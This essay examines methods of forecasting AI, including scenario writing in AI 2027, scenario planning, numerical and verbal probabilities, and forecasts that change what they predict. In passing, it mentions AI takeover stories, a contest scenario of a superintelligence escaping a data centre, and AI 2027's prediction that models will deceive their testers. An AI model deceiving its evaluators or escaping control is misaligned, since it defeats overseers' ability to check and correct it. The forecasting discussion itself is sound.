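Kokotajlo's main defence is that writing a scenario year by year makes the writer notice things. While working on his 2021 scenario, he asked himself what chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers, and that users would then demand more personality. He says he would not otherwise have thought about it. A later, unpublished scenario led him to the idea that companies falling behind in a race would start calling for safety rules, because a slowdown would now help them.

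Another idea came from the war games the team played before writing the later parts of *AI 2027*. A player suggested using very capable AI to build a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which might allow agreements that are impossible now. But the president in the game also tested officials for loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

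These ideas are interesting, and a list of median dates would not have produced them. But nobody knows whether reliable lie detectors are feasible, and working out their consequences in detail does not make them more likely. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge its probability.

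Scenarios also help people find out where they disagree. Two people who each write a one-page scenario with dates might find that they expect the same things for three years, but that one then expects an intelligence explosion and the other gradual economic change. Kokotajlo has run workshops where people write scenarios for three hours, then hang them on a wall in order of how fast events unfold. Even two short, amateurish scenarios can produce a question worth forecasting properly.

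Several scenarios together can roughly show a forecaster's probability distribution. If she honestly draws them at random from her own beliefs, each has an even chance of putting AGI before her median date. With two scenarios, there is a 50% chance that her median lies between their dates. With five, there is a 94% chance that it lies between the earliest and latest dates. A single scenario gives no such range, so a forecaster who wants to convey a distribution needs to write several.

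*AI 2027* follows what its writers thought likely at each step, in a fast version, so it is not a random draw from possible futures. Its two endings also share everything up to late 2027. The team hoped other people would write different scenarios, but its contest attracted only about 15 entries, mostly of poor quality. Kokotajlo told Sun he marked entries down for implausibility. In one, the world was normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of a data centre, and in another a speech by the Pope led to global governance. The marks reflect the judges' own views of the future, so a contest like this can improve the writing but doesn't test whether those views are right.

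### Testing a policy against a story

In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group proposes that anyone recommending an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each company or government is acting in its own interest. The group gives several examples of what this can expose:

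- **A slogan.** Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may find that they have no idea what it would involve.
- **A bad analogy.** Retraining programmes helped after earlier waves of automation because displaced workers had other jobs to go to. If AGI can do the new jobs as well, the story stalls.
- **A missing next step.** A government that beats China to AGI by a year has to decide what to do with that year.
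- **An inconsistency.** In a draft of the group's own next scenario, the United States and China agreed to a pause that nobody had the technology to verify. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed its real priorities.

The last example is the most persuasive because the exercise changed the minds of the people doing it. But the group admits that a policy can pass the test without being good.

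Failing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The group considers how a law that makes AI companies liable for harm would work in the world of *AI 2027*. It would do little there, because a company racing a Chinese rival has to decide whether to trust its own AI, and a lawsuit would come far too late. If the main danger is instead criminals misusing AI, the courts survive and the same law could work well. The result therefore depends on the scenario, and choosing between scenarios means judging which is more likely. The group acknowledges this but thinks the exercise is still useful because it brings disagreement about which scenario is more likely into the open.

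A commenter on AI Futures Project objected that governments do not reliably follow their interests, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The reply was that a plan may rely on a president behaving irrationally, as long as the planner explains why that is likely. Another commenter pointed out that scenarios rest on the unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to order a pause and enforce it, which is also reasonable to check.

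The group also concedes that its method can mislead its users. Writing a story in detail makes it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, as happened to Tetlock's experts. Its answer is to write many scenarios and favour policies that work in most of them.

### Planning without probabilities

Military and business planners have worked this way for decades. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, so that officials would think through decisions they preferred to avoid. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and colleagues at the oil company Shell described several futures to its managers, including one in which oil prices rose sharply. This happened in late 1973, and Shell's planners said the exercise had helped the company react faster than its rivals.

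Planners in this tradition usually refuse to give probabilities. They worry that managers who see one scenario marked 60% will plan for that one and forget the rest. The approach has spread beyond oil companies. *Comparing Political Futures* describes how scenarios became common among scholars of particular regions after the Cold War. CFG, a European think tank, drew on scenario projects by RAND and Shell for its own scenarios about advanced AI.

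There is little evidence that scenario planning improves decisions, given how popular the method is. The Shell story concerns one company and one shock, and comes largely from people who worked on the scenarios. Companies whose scenarios missed what happened have had less reason to publicise them. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. That is probably an improvement, since people's ranges tend to be too narrow, but it doesn't show that scenarios lead to better decisions.

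Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for AI. They advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of looking for the one correct date. Armed forces prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. Officials should likewise prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and difficult, including an early AGI.

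An invented example shows how much a planner can work out without probabilities. The scores, from 0 to 100, show how well each plan turns out.

| Plan | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2040 | No AGI this century | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 80 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Wait and see | 10 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Hire experts and build monitoring | 60 | 70 | 70 | 20 |

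Hiring experts is never the best plan, but it is always within 20 points of it, so a cautious planner could choose it without forecasting anything.

Someone who wants the best average result needs a forecast, but a rough one is enough. If the chance of AGI in 2028 is p and the other two futures are equally likely, hiring experts gives the best average result when p is between about 23% and 64%. Two officials who put p at 30% and 60% would therefore choose the same plan. An official who puts it at 10% should wait, and one who puts it at 80% should take emergency measures.

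The choice of columns also matters. Anyone can invent a future in which a given plan fails, so planners have to leave out futures they consider too unlikely, which requires a judgement about probability. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* similarly notes that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner must decide which are more likely. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a bad enough catastrophe.

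Language models wrote most of the prose in Sarma and colleagues' report. The team gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 outlines and direction, then checked and revised the drafts, which sometimes cited papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but stayed alert to blind spots that all the models might share. The companies that make these models have a large stake in what governments believe about AGI. The advice could still be right, and its reasoning is easy to check, but the report summarises existing work and so adds little evidence that scenario planning works.

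### Vague events and vague probabilities

A forecast can be vague about what will happen, about how likely it is, or both. *AI 2027* describes events precisely but mostly doesn't say how likely they are. People sometimes defend leaving out probabilities by arguing that a number would suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has.

In 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", without giving a number. Sherman Kent, who ran the office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When an official told him the phrase had suggested something much less likely, Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the sentence. Kent proposed fixed meanings for such phrases, such as about 75% for "probable", but many analysts disliked the idea.

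Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision of numerical forecasts makes them more accurate. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament to the coarse categories that ordinary phrases express, then scored them again. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Extreme probabilities and questions about the next few weeks did not fully explain the loss.

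Rounding can make a forecast less accurate. If the scale from 0% to 100% is divided into seven equal categories, a forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 2% chance must round to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest category. Her expected Brier score rises from 0.0196 to 0.0222, which is 13% worse. Someone who believes 50% loses nothing, because 50% is already the midpoint of its category. Using vague words instead of numbers therefore loses the most accuracy when a forecaster knows enough to be nearly certain.

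The tournament questions mostly resolved within about a year, and nobody has shown that the difference between 20% and 25% is meaningful for AGI in 2040. But the difference between 20% and 80% surely is, and a forecast made in words can leave even that unclear. Marcus, for example, writes that he highly doubts AGI will arrive within three years but can't promise it won't within ten. That could mean a 2% or a 40% chance within ten years, which would call for very different policies.

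Numbers can make a story unpleasant to read. AI Futures Project points out how awkward it would be to write that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot. Putting the probabilities in footnotes or expandable boxes would solve this, and *AI 2027* already has plenty of both. Graders could then score each major turn separately, without the numbers interrupting the story.

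### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is an essay rather than a scenario. "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, regulators have to approve it, and someone has to accept liability when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits will hold back AI's effects even if its abilities improve quickly.

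| | *AI 2027* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Automated AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year | The economy absorbs AI slowly, whatever happens in the laboratory |
| Economic transformation | Within a few years | Over decades |
| Dates | Month by month | No detailed timetable |
| Easiest way to be wrong | Many dated events fail to happen | The economy changes very quickly |

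Counting errors would be a poor way to compare *AI 2027* with Narayanan and Kapoor's work. *AI 2027* makes far more claims that could prove wrong, so it has far more visible errors. Narayanan and Kapoor could go ten years without an obvious error, partly because they may be right and partly because a forecast of "decades" is hard to disprove that soon. They have also argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, so nobody should expect them to supply numbers.

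A better comparison would test the two views where their predictions differ, but so far there is little evidence of that kind. Sarma and colleagues conclude that present economic data support both. People have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology, but a study of Danish workers found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Weak effects like these fit both a slow technology and the early years of a fast one, because companies often spend a long time reorganising before the gains appear.

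METR's November estimate supports *AI 2027*'s view of research. Sarma and colleagues had warned that automating research might only keep progress at its usual pace, but at Anthropic the pace seems to have doubled. Someone who expects slow diffusion can still accept this, since the acceleration happened inside one AI company.

The main test will come if a company automates AI research and its models become far more capable. In *AI 2027*, robots and new factories then transform the economy within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most industries to look much as they did before. The two sides could agree now on a measure, such as whether American output per hour grows by more than 5% in any year before 2032. If one side gave that a 60% chance and the other 5%, such growth should shift the odds towards the first side by a factor of 12, and its absence should shift them towards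 the second by a factor of about 2.4. A deadline like this would also make Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" easier to check.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An AI forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. The usual precedent is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving. Sarma and colleagues describe how the industry came to plan around it. Companies believed they would fall behind if they missed the trend, so they spent what it took to keep up. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

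Marcus thinks *AI 2027* is speeding up AI development, against its writers' wishes. He argues that stories about imminent AGI help AI companies raise money, and that a plot about a race with China encourages hawks in both countries. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry keeps him up at night. He replies that the companies would have found another excuse for going fast. He also compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where the passengers should tell the driver even though the driver might accelerate. Neither man has measured the effect. Vance has said he read the scenario, but that does not show whether it influenced him, or in which direction.

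Sun also asked whether models trained on stories about AI takeovers might learn to act them out. Kokotajlo was less worried about this. He agreed that companies should remove such stories from the training data, but said an AI would be too dangerous to use anyway if its safety depended on the fiction it was trained on.

A forecaster who knows that people will react to her forecast can sometimes account for their reaction. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough caution to lower the chance by half a point. If she publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 30% and her forecast is wrong, but if she publishes 40%, the true chance falls by 20 points to 40%, which matches her forecast.

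Now suppose publishing the forecast makes the disaster more likely. The chance is 20% if she stays silent, and each percentage point in her published forecast raises it by half a point. The accurate forecast is again 40%. She has reduced the danger by a third in the first case and doubled it in the second, yet her scores would be the same on average. Scoring can therefore show whether a public forecast was accurate, but not whether publishing it was a good idea.

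A warning that people act on is even harder to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if AI companies carry on as they are, and another gives 4%. If the companies carry on and nothing terrible happens, the first had given that outcome a 60% chance and the second 96%, so it favours the second by a factor of 1.6. If governments instead step in and cut the risk by nine-tenths, a safe outcome has a 96% chance according to the first and 99.6% according to the second. The factor is then only about 1.04, so observers learn almost nothing about who was right.

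If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the person who warned of it will say that the warning worked, and a sceptic will say that there was never any danger. People had the same argument after the year 2000, when very little went wrong after governments and companies had spent huge sums fixing computers that might misread the date. Some countries that had spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that at least part of the effort was unnecessary. There are fewer such comparisons for AI, because a handful of companies build the leading systems and a catastrophe might spread beyond one country.

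Forecasters can still make part of a warning testable. *AI 2027* includes events that should come before any disaster, such as models deceiving the people who test them, and a late government response would not prevent those events. If Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the signs they expect even if AI development slows in time to avert disaster, with a probability and a date for each, observers could check that part of the warning whether or not the disaster happened.
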